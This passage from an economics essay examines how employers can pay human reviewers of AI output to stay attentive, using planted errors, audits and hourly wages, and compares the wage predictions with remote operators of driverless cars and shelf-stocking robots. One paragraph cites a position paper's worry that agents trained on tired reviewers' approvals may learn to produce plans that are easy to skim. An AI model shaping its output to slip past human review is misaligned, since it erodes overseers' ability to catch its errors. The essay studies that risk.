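People who work with AI also ease off, although reading code differs from looking for a knife in an X-ray image. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and found that those with a better AI made less effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. People can therefore put too little effort into a case and still trust the AI too little, and a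 bonus for effort would correct only the first mistake.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect such findings to older research on automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing AI agents wears down the abilities that reviewers need. Users tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely, and over time they lose skill at the underlying work. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim. The paper is a position paper based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how quickly reviewers' skills decline.

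If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a bonus that keeps a reviewer careful this year may not be enough next year, because the same reading will take more effort and catch fewer errors.

### Planting errors and paying for catches

An employer can break the link between the bonus and the machines' error rate by planting errors. Employers can use planted errors to measure attention, as described earlier, but Yin and colleagues use them to set pay. The employer makes the AI's answer wrong in a random share *ρ* of cases and pays a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one. Reviewers don't know which cases these are, so they have to be careful with all of them. The bonus must be at least

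*e* / (*ρ* × *d*),

which doesn't depend on how often the machines make real errors. The table uses the same *e* and *d* as before and assumes that each planted error costs $10 to prepare.

| Share of cases with a planted error | Bonus per catch | Average bonus per case | Cost of planting, per case | Days without a bonus, at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $125 | $1 | $0.10 | 67% |
| 5% | $25 | $1 | $0.50 | 13% |
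| 20% | $6.25 | $1 | $2.00 | Almost none |

Planting more errors makes pay steadier, but it costs more to prepare and uses up review capacity. If 5% of cases contain planted errors, one review in 20 is spent on a test instead of real work. The total of $1.50 per case is still far below the $124.75 needed to pay for correct results when the machines err in 1% of cases. Paying only for the right answer, instead of for a flag, also removes the reward for flagging everything. If the reviewer can only approve or refuse, the employer can't do this and would still need to deduct pay for false alarms.

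Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted errors, or they will look only for those. Yin and colleagues suggest that employers either alter correct AI answers or reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altering answers is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors that look unnatural. Real mistakes look natural but become scarce as the AI improves. Either way, the employer has to remove any planted error that the reviewer misses before it does harm.

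Yin and colleagues tested their method, which combines planted errors with a better choice of which cases to send to people. It reached the same statistical precision for about 80% less money on survey data and 70% less on protein data. But these savings depend on how workers respond to pay, which Yin and colleagues assumed rather than observed.

Planted errors might also help by making errors less rare. With 1% real errors and 5% planted ones, reviewers would find something wrong in about one case in 17. The evidence that this improves attention is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, and it also caused more false alarms.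 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that inserting test cases was no better at finding cancers than having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which also studies planted targets, calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn and difficult to mitigate". Planted errors therefore seem more useful for deciding whom to pay than for keeping reviewers attentive.

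### Audits, breaks and pay by the hour

How well random audits work depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose an expert rechecks a tenth of all cases and the employer fines reviewers for missed errors. At the 1% error rate, the fine would have to be 1/(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.8) = $1,250, because the auditor rarely finds an error. If the auditor instead looks at recordings to see whether the reviewer opened the evidence and gave a reason, the error rate doesn't matter, and a deduction of $10 for each skipped check would be enough. But reviewers can open files without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure may stop being informative once people work toward it, and that it is a form of workplace surveillance.

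Breaks and rotation deal with fatigue, which pay can't remove. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers were much less likely to refuse a command that came late in a long session. A ten-minute break in every two hours reduces review capacity by about 8%. To make up for this, a reviewer who noticed 60% of errors would have to notice about 65.5%. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This takes more time, but it maintains the skill needed to recognize a mistake.

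Paying a fixed amount per case encourages reviewers to rush. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but it doesn't reward care unless careless reviewers risk losing a job worth keeping. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) builds on a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which firms discourage shirking by paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that workers have something to lose if they are fired.

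Suppose a reviewer handles six cases an hour for 160 hours a month, or 960 cases. Careless work saves $1 of effort per case, or $960 a month. The employer plants five errors a month and dismisses anyone who misses all five. A careful reviewer misses all five about once in 3,000 months, while one who reads nothing always does. If the reviewer expects the job to last another two years, a month of carelessness puts 3,840 hours of future work at risk. The employer can then deter carelessness by paying an extra 25 cents an hour, on top of what the reviewer could earn elsewhere and the $6 an hour that covers the effort. If the reviewer expects the job to last only three more months, the extra pay has to be $2 an hour.

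The table compares the average cost per case of these methods at an error rate of 1%. It assumes that inspecting a recording costs $5 and leaves out any extra pay for risk.

| Way of paying for attention | Cost per case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct result | $124.75 | Pays mostly for the machine's own successes |
| Bonus for each real error caught | $1.00 | Uncertain pay, false alarms, and the need to confirm each catch |
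| Bonus for planted errors in 5% of cases | $1.50 | Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors |
| Deduction for skipped checks, with a tenth of cases inspected | $1.50 | Reviewers may go through the motions |
| Hourly pay with the threat of dismissal, three months left in the job | $1.38 | Costs more as the end of the job approaches |

Hourly pay needs few planted errors because the employer judges a whole month's work at once, so it is probably the most practical choice for permanent staff. Bonuses suit people who review only occasionally and have no job to lose.

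The threat of dismissal is weaker when reviewers expect AI to replace them soon. Gans and Landry study workers whose cooperation trains the AI that will take over their jobs. The firm has to pay these workers more to keep them from shirking, because their jobs end when the training is finished. A firm that pays only wages may therefore train its AI more slowly. Gans and Landry find that a credible bonus for completing the training, equal to the premium the worker would have earned without AI, removes both the extra pay and the delay. Employers may thus need to promise reviewers whose corrections train an automated replacement a payment at the end of the job as well as a good hourly wage.

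## Comparing the predicted wage with what reviewers are paid

A direct test of the wage formula would need four figures from the same employer: how many requests a reviewer answers in an hour, how often the answers help, how much a useful answer is worth, and what the reviewer earns. Companies with driverless vehicles employ people in nearly the role the formula describes, but they don't disclose most of these figures. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their reviewers step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The truck company Aurora said only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

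The companies do collect figures close to the formula's two parts. In its reply to the senator, Waymo lists "correctness and handling time" as its measures of a reviewer's performance, and Motional, which develops driverless taxis, tracks whether its reviewers resolve a request and how long they take. An outsider without these figures can still work backward from reviewers' pay to how useful they would have to be, and judge whether that is believable.

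### How many cars one reviewer covers

Waymo had about 70 reviewers on duty in February 2026, each covering about 43 cars. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. Staffing 70 positions for all 168 hours of a week takes 11,760 hours of review, or about one hour for every 340 miles.

The 43 cars include some that are parked or charging, so a reviewer covers fewer moving cars. The ratio also counts positions, not people. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week, filling one position around the clock takes 4.2 people, so Waymo would need about 294 reviewers, or one for every ten cars. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, cites a *New York Times* investigation that reported 1.5 workers per taxi at Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. If that figure counts everyone on the payroll, it should be compared with the estimate of one reviewer for every ten cars, which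 makes the gap between the companies a factor of 15 instead of 65.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, says the fleet will reach 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October. At February's ratio of reviewers to cars, it would need 93 to 105 reviewers on duty. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen over time and that it expected staffing to change accordingly, so the actual number may be lower.

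These staffing ratios are consistent with different request rates, depending on how busy reviewers are. Waymo describes the usual exchange as lasting only seconds. Suppose that a request takes 30 seconds and that reviewers are busy half of the time. Each reviewer then handles 60 requests an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles and nearly two per ride. If reviewers were busy only a tenth of the time, there would be one request for every 28 miles.

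Waymo also reports that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before a reviewer answers. In the formula, this means that review capacity is very high and the chance that a review helps is low. Some requests are also much smaller than the cone example in the first section, such as when a reviewer may only have to check whether a car is empty or clean.

### What reviewers of driverless cars earn

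None of the seven companies' replies gives a wage, but some job advertisements do. GrabJobs' *Vehicle Teleoperator Robotics(On-site)* reposts an unnamed employer's advertisement for a remote assistance operator in Austin, Texas, at $24 to $28 an hour on a six-month contract. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* lists $25.25 to $30.60 an hour in Fremont, California, plus cash and stock awards, for a job that may not be remote. Zoox's *Team Lead, Fusion Center Operations (2nd Shift)* (2026) offers $97,000 to $125,000 a year (about $47 to $60 an hour for 2,080 hours) plus equity for leading a team in the company's remote operations.

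The middle of the Austin range is $26 an hour. Adding 25% for other employment costs, as before, brings what the employer pays for an hour of review to $32.50. If that hour covers 34 rides, as at Waymo, review costs about 96 cents a ride.

The value of a useful review, *v*, is harder to establish. When Motional's reviewers can't resolve a problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, reports that Waymo pays gig workers up to $24 for about the simplest visit of this kind, closing a door that a passenger has left open. A blocked taxi with a passenger inside surely costs more than that, so $24 is a cautious estimate of *v*.

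At $24 per useful answer, reviewers cover their cost with 1.35 useful answers an hour, or one for every 25 rides. Suppose they handle 60 requests an hour and one answer in ten saves the company a visit. Those six useful answers are worth $144 an hour, and after the added costs the formula allows a wage of about $115, more than four times the advertised wage.

| Useful answers per hour | Rides per useful answer | Value at $24 each | Highest wage the employer could pay |
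|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | $12 | $9.60 |
| 1.35 | 25 | $32.50 | $26 |
| 3 | 11 | $72 | $57.60 |
| 6 | 5.7 | $144 | $115.20 |

The advertised pay fits the formula only if reviewers give a useful answer in about one ride in 25, or if a useful answer is worth less than the price of having someone close a door. Either is possible. The calculation also combines one employer's pay with another's workload. But even if reviewers are very useful, there are good reasons to expect their pay to be lower than the formula predicts.

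### When the cars are scarce

In the model, a firm that hires another reviewer also rents more machines for that person to serve. Waymo can't do this at short notice. As Herger points out, it needs more vehicles before it can expand, and nobody else rents out cars with its software. With 3,000 cars on the road and 70 reviewers who already answer within seconds, a 71st would speed up the answers slightly and rescue almost no more rides. The average reviewer might be worth $144 an hour to the company while one more reviewer is worth $10.

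This is the case of scarce machines, in which most of the gain from working together goes to the machines' owner. Austin and Phoenix each have far more people who could learn to review than cars for them to help. At Waymo's ratio, even adding 1,500 cars would require only about 35 more reviewers on duty, too few to affect wages in a large city. The Austin employer asked for experience in technical support, dispatch or operations, so it probably had to match the pay in those jobs.

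Reviewers may be the bottleneck at busy times. Zoox wrote to the senator that it monitors in real time how busy its reviewers are and, if necessary, reduces the number of taxis available, brings in more reviewers or transfers work to another center. If an additional reviewer kept 20 taxis on the road at such a time, and each taxi earned $10 an hour after running costs, that hour of review would be worth $200. The reviewer still wouldn't earn $200, because Zoox can call in a colleague at the normal rate. For pay to rise, the shortage would have to last longer than it takes to train someone, which is about 60 days at Motional.

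The advertised ranges also allow a check that doesn't require guessing *v*. If two reviewers on the same team answer equally well and one handles 50% more requests, the formula predicts that the faster one earns 50% more. The top of the Austin range is only 17% above the bottom, and the top of Tesla's is 21% above. So hourly pay probably doesn't follow individual speed closely, although bonuses might make up some of the difference. Aurora's reviewers, for example, are eligible for an annual bonus and equity.

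### Shelf-stocking robots run from Manila

A case from Japan comes closer to supplying all the figures. The Tokyo company Telexistence makes robots that restock shelves in convenience stores. When a robot drops a can, a person in the Philippines puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses the robot's arm to pick it up. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which retells an investigation by Rest of World, reports that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each worker manages up to 50 of them for $250 to $315 a month. The South China Morning Post had earlier reported the company's own figure, that the robots need help only 2% of the time.

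If 4% is the share of tasks that fail, these numbers are consistent. The earlier formula for machines per reviewer implies that, with 50 machines and a request rate of 0.04, a rescue takes half as long as the robot spends on a task (*c* = 0.5). Fifty robots that each fail on 4% of their tasks leave undone as much work as two robots that never fail would complete, so a reviewer who rescues nearly all of these tasks is worth about as much as two such robots.

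Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* puts Japan's minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month. If a robot replaces one shelf stocker at that wage while the reviewer is on duty, the reviewer's rescues are worth $4,800 a month. The reviewer earns about $283 a month, the middle of the reported range, so the formula's figure is 17 times the actual pay.

The reviewers may serve far fewer than 50 robots each. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* describes around 60 people who monitor robots in more than 300 stores, day and night. If there is one robot per store and the 60 work in three equal shifts, each covers 15 robots. If all 60 work at once, each covers five.

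| Robots per reviewer | Output rescued, in robots | Value per month | Value divided by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | $4,800 | 17 |
| 15 | 0.6 | $1,440 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | $480 | 1.7 |

The last column halves if a robot does only half of a stocker's work, and halves again if the robots fail 2% of the time instead of 4%. A shop clerk could also pick up the can. Two minutes of a clerk's time cost about 46 cents at the Japanese minimum wage, so no store would pay much more than that for a rescue. Fifteen rescues an hour would be worth about $7, while the person in Manila is paid roughly $1.60 an hour. But if a dropped can would stop the robot for the rest of the night, the rescue is worth much more than 46 cents.

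Under most of these assumptions, reviewers are paid much less than the value they add. Their pay is about what a call-center agent earns, according to Outsource Accelerator, as one would expect if reviewers' other job options set their wage. Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* calls the Philippines the call-center capital of the world and describes the industry's low salaries and insecure jobs. A company that needs 60 reviewers can find them there without raising pay.

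The difference between $283 and the value of the rescues goes to someone other than the reviewers. FamilyMart, one of the convenience-store chains, pays Telexistence a single monthly fee that covers the robot, its maintenance and the remote staff. Astro Robotics, a separate firm in Manila, employs the reviewers. The stores, Telexistence and Astro Robotics could each be keeping part of the difference, and the published figures don't show how they divide it.

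### How much employer power could explain

Economists call an employer a monopsonist if it is large enough in a labor market that its hiring affects the wage. Suppose a company employs ten reviewers at $26 an hour and has to offer $27 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, its wage bill rises from $260 to $297 an hour. The eleventh reviewer earns $27 but costs the company $37, so it won't hire anyone who adds less than $37 an hour. The wage therefore stays below the marginal product, even if no one breaks a contract or colludes with a rival.

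The size of the gap depends on how readily people come and go when pay changes. Let ε be the percentage by which the number of willing reviewers rises when the wage rises by 1%. At the most profitable wage,

wage = marginal product × ε / (1 + ε).

If ε is 4, reviewers earn 80% of what the last one adds. If it is 1, they earn half.

This seems unlikely to explain the pay gap for the shelf-stocking robots. For pay to be a seventeenth of the marginal product, ε would have to be 1/16, so a 10% pay cut would drive away fewer than 1% of reviewers, even though they could earn the same money in a call center. In the case with five robots per reviewer, ε would have to be about 1.4, which is plausible. A shortage of machines better explains a very large gap. An additional reviewer in Manila adds little if no robot is waiting for help, so their marginal product may be close to $283 even though the reviewers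 already at work rescue far more than that.

An employer can tell the two explanations apart by asking whether it would hire more applicants at the current wage. It would if it has market power, because each adds more than they earn, but not if it is short of machines, because they would have nothing to do.

Agencies complicate the comparison in the United States as well. The Austin advertisement offers health insurance through HireArt, a staffing company. Continuum Resource Network's *TeleOperations Operator* (2026) recruits contract workers for Zoox, and Waymo uses outside vendors to run its Philippine centers. If a vendor bills $40 for an hour of reviewing and pays the reviewer $26, the company that uses the reviews must value that hour at $40 or more. Because the vendor's share can account for a gap between the formula's figure and the wage, the gap alone doesn't show that the employer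 underpays.

### Review work that crosses borders

Reviewers can work from anywhere with a good internet connection. Ide and Talamàs study this kind of work in a separate paper, *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2026). The basic formula doesn't include location, so it predicts that two people who answer the same requests equally fast and equally well will earn the same wherever they live.

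The advertised pay in Austin is about 16 times what the robot reviewers in Manila earn per hour, if the Manila reviewers work 40 hours a week. The jobs differ, but no plausible difference in speed or accuracy would explain a factor of 16. Distance hardly reduces capacity, either. According to Waymo, a signal takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the company's American centers, and 250 milliseconds between a car and its centers abroad. Reviewing from abroad therefore adds a fifth of a second to a round trip, which is less than 1% of a 30-second request.

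The number of reviewing jobs probably explains more. Suppose 1,000 people in one country would review for $2 an hour and 1,000 equally good people in another would do it for $20. If employers need 700 reviewers, they can hire them all in the first country at about $2. If they need 1,500, they also have to hire in the second country at $20. Employers would then compete for reviewers in the first country, and pay there would rise toward $20 as long as reviewers could switch employers easily. A reviewer's pay in Manila therefore depends on where the last reviewer hired lives. So far, low-wage countries can supply as many reviewers as employers need, at least where the law and customers allow hiring there.

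Companies keep some review work at home. About half of Waymo's reviewers are in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license and a certified level of English. A team in the United States takes the hardest cases, which involve handling collisions, talking to police and arranging towing. This extends the older hierarchies across a border. The car handles what it can, reviewers in either country handle most of what remains, and the senior American team takes the exceptions. If that team earns more, this could be because its members rescue more cases or because people with their experience have better alternatives in Arizona and Michigan.

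Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with reviewers overseas. Senator Markey's office objects that these reviewers don't need an American license and that their connection is slower. If a law required an American license, pay for the work that moved to the United States would rise from Manila wages to Phoenix wages. It would still be below the formula's figure, because there would still be many more licensed drivers than jobs.

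### Watching and waiting

The same hourly pay can also cover very different amounts of review. The Austin operator has to monitor cars continuously and intervene before something goes wrong, whereas Waymo's reviewers see a car only after it requests help. Suppose the Austin operator watches four cars and each needs help once every two hours. At $26 an hour, the employer pays $13 per intervention. A reviewer who answers 60 requests an hour at the same wage earns about 43 cents per request.

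The formula counts only requests, so it would make the second job look 30 times as productive. But the first operator's job is to notice problems that the car doesn't report, which generate no requests, and most of the pay is for being ready. An estimate for such a job requires the number of failures that nobody would otherwise have caught and the damage each would have done, as in the earlier treatment of sampling.

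Estimates of hourly review capacity also have to account for breaks. Reviewers at May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company in Michigan, actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of a day that lasts from 9:45 in the morning to 6 in the evening. Tesla's reviewers work about 7.5 hours in their seats. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, with lunch and other breaks. If May Mobility measured hourly review capacity during active work and multiplied it by the length of the whole day, it would overestimate the day's reviews by about a fifth.

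Mistakes also reduce the predicted wage. Senator Markey's office reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a reviewer gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. If one answer in a million led to a $100,000 mistake, the average value of an answer would fall by 10 cents, or $6 an hour at 60 requests an hour. Waymo withdraws a reviewer's certification as soon as they make a mistake and requires new training before they return. Like the threat of dismissal, this deters mistakes less where reviewing pays no better than nearby call center work.

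### Piece rates in translation and weaving

Translators who correct machine translations are reviewers in a more literal sense, and many of them earn a fixed amount per word, so their pay depends on how much text they get through, not on how much they improve it. If an agency pays 4 cents a word, a translator with a good machine draft might get through 1,000 words in an hour, correct 10 errors and earn $40. With a poor draft, the same translator might get through 500 words in an hour and earn $20, half as much for correcting 50 errors, five times as many.

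Paying for the amount of text changed would reverse this, but it would also reward unnecessary rewriting and pay nothing to a translator who confirmed that a contract was already correct. An agency could instead test a sample of each draft and quote a separate rate for it. If every draft then brings in about $40 an hour, the translator has no reason to avoid the poor ones. The hourly figure still depends on what translators can earn elsewhere.

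Piece rates are also easy to misread when machines improve, because hourly pay depends on the number of words checked per hour as well as the price per word. If better drafts let the translator check 1,250 words an hour and the agency cuts the rate from 4 cents to 3.2, the translator still earns $40 an hour. Someone who saw only the 20% drop in the price per word could mistake it for a pay cut, as it would have been if the translator's speed hadn't changed.

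Cotton weavers are an older example. In a nineteenth-century mill, one weaver tended several power looms, tying broken threads and replacing empty shuttles. A broken thread was in effect a request for the weaver's attention. Later looms broke fewer threads and, from the 1890s, some refilled their own shuttles, so each weaver could tend more of them. The formula for machines per reviewer applies unchanged to looms per weaver.

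The wage formula doesn't apply to weavers, because a loom without a weaver stops at the first broken thread. An AI system that works alone still completes some of its tasks, and its owner charges for those. Suppose a loom produces cloth worth 5 cents an hour after the cost of the cotton, and costs 2 cents an hour to own. Four looms leave 12 cents an hour for the weaver, and eight leave 24. If mills compete for weavers and can buy as many looms as they like, doubling the number of looms per weaver doubles the weaver's pay, even though the weaver ties no more threads than before. Each repair is worth more because the loom runs longer before the next one.

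Mills usually paid by the piece, so a weaver's share of the gain depended on how far the mill cut the rate. If the eight looms made 40 yards an hour instead of 20 and the mill cut the rate from 0.6 cents a yard to 0.4, hourly pay rose from 12 cents to 16 while output doubled. A mill could keep the lower rate only if the weavers had no better offer.

A driverless taxi falls between the AI system and the loom. It completes most trips alone, but if it can't get past a roadblock, it earns nothing until someone helps. If reviewers disappeared for a day, more and more of the fleet would stop, so the value at stake for reviewers as a group is most of the fleet's earnings, as it was for the weavers. Adding one reviewer still only shortens the wait for help slightly.

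### People who grade AI output

The wage formula counts only the trip the reviewer rescued, but the reviewer's answer can also be useful later. Motional wrote to Senator Markey that the routes its reviewers approve can become training data, which should reduce the need for help over time.

People who only grade or correct the output of AI models produce only this second kind of value, because no customer is waiting for the answer they correct. Suppose a correction prevents an error that would have recurred 1,000 times and cost 2 cents each time. The correction is worth $20 to the developer, while fixing one of those cases would have been worth 2 cents. The number of future cases matters more here than the reviewer's speed. A correction is worth nothing if the model has already learned the same thing from someone else.

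The grader won't receive the $20 if many people could make the same correction. To judge which of two replies is more polite, the developer can hire anyone who reads the language, so pay will be close to what such people earn in other work. Finding the mistake in a diagnosis requires a doctor, and a doctor who earns $150 an hour in a clinic won't grade answers for $30, even if the answers are of little use to the developer.

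Higher pay for experts therefore doesn't prove that pay follows usefulness, since both explanations predict it. Their predictions differ when the same doctors work on different projects. If usefulness sets the rate, doctors should earn more on a project where their corrections greatly improve the model than on one where the model is nearly perfect. If their alternatives set the rate, they should earn about the same on both, and the developer should stop buying corrections for the second project once they are no longer worth $150 an hour. The same comparison would work for graders in different countries. Equal pay for equally useful corrections would support the formula, while pay that followed local wages would support the explanation based on alternatives.

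### Reviewers hired to satisfy a rule

Regulators decide how many reviewers some employers must have. According to a comparison reproduced by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. Under a one-to-three rule, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At $26 an hour, reviewers' wages would come to $8.67 per car per hour, compared with about 60 cents at Waymo's own ratio.

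As in the bank example, such a rule can support a wage far above the formula's figure if few people qualify. It can also lower each reviewer's measured usefulness, because it spreads the same few requests over 14 times as many people. An analyst who saw few requests and normal wages might wrongly conclude that each request was extremely valuable.

### How payroll records could isolate oversight

Single job advertisements are weak evidence of what review pays, because the jobs include other duties. The Austin operator also writes up incidents and helps find their causes. The Zoox team lead works on testing and product development, so the job's higher pay, about twice as much per hour, doesn't measure the value of harder requests. An advertisement also shows only what an employer offered on one day, not what anyone accepted.

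A better comparison would match jobs that differ only in oversight. A company might employ two groups of dispatchers in the same city, with the same experience and shifts, and have only one group answer requests from machines. If that group earns $27 and the other earns $25, the extra duty adds $2 to the wage. The figure to compare with the formula would still be the full $27, because reviewing takes the dispatchers away from their other work.

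Payroll records from before and after a software update would be even more informative. In 2022, about 90% of the requests at Motional concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 6%, mainly because the cars could now change lanes and steer around them. If all other requests stayed as frequent as before, the total number of requests fell by 89%. The remaining requests were probably harder, and the formula predicts a lower wage if reviewers had been better at handling obstacles than other requests.

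To check this, Motional would need its own records of the success rate for each kind of request, the time each took, and the reviewers' pay in both years. If pay stayed level while success rates and times changed a great deal, that would be strong evidence that the local labor market sets the wage and that the formula sets only how many reviewers the company is willing to employ.
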